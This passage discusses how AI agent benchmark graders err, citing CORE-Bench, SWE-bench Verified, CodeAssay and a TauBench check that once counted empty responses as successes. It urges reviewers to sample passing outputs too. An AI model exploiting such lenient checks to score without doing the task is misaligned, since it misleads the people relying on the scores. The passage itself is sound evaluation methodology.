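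Published failures show how checks go wrong, but not how often, because researchers usually start from results that look odd. When the maintainers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and grading errors were hard to spot among so many genuine failures. The errors became obvious only once a strong agent had few genuine failures left. The auditors of SWE-bench Verified also started from tasks that o3 had failed. *CodeAssay* comes closer to a real error rate because its auditors regraded both passing and failing programs, but its 9% figure applies to one collection of programming tasks.

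Wrongly failed outputs probably get more attention than wrongly passed ones, because a company whose model scores 42% has a good reason to examine the grader, while few people investigate a score they like. Checks can also be far too lenient. The CORE-Bench maintainers mention that TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, once counted empty responses as successes. A developer who reads only the failures would never find such an error, so any sample for review should include outputs that passed.
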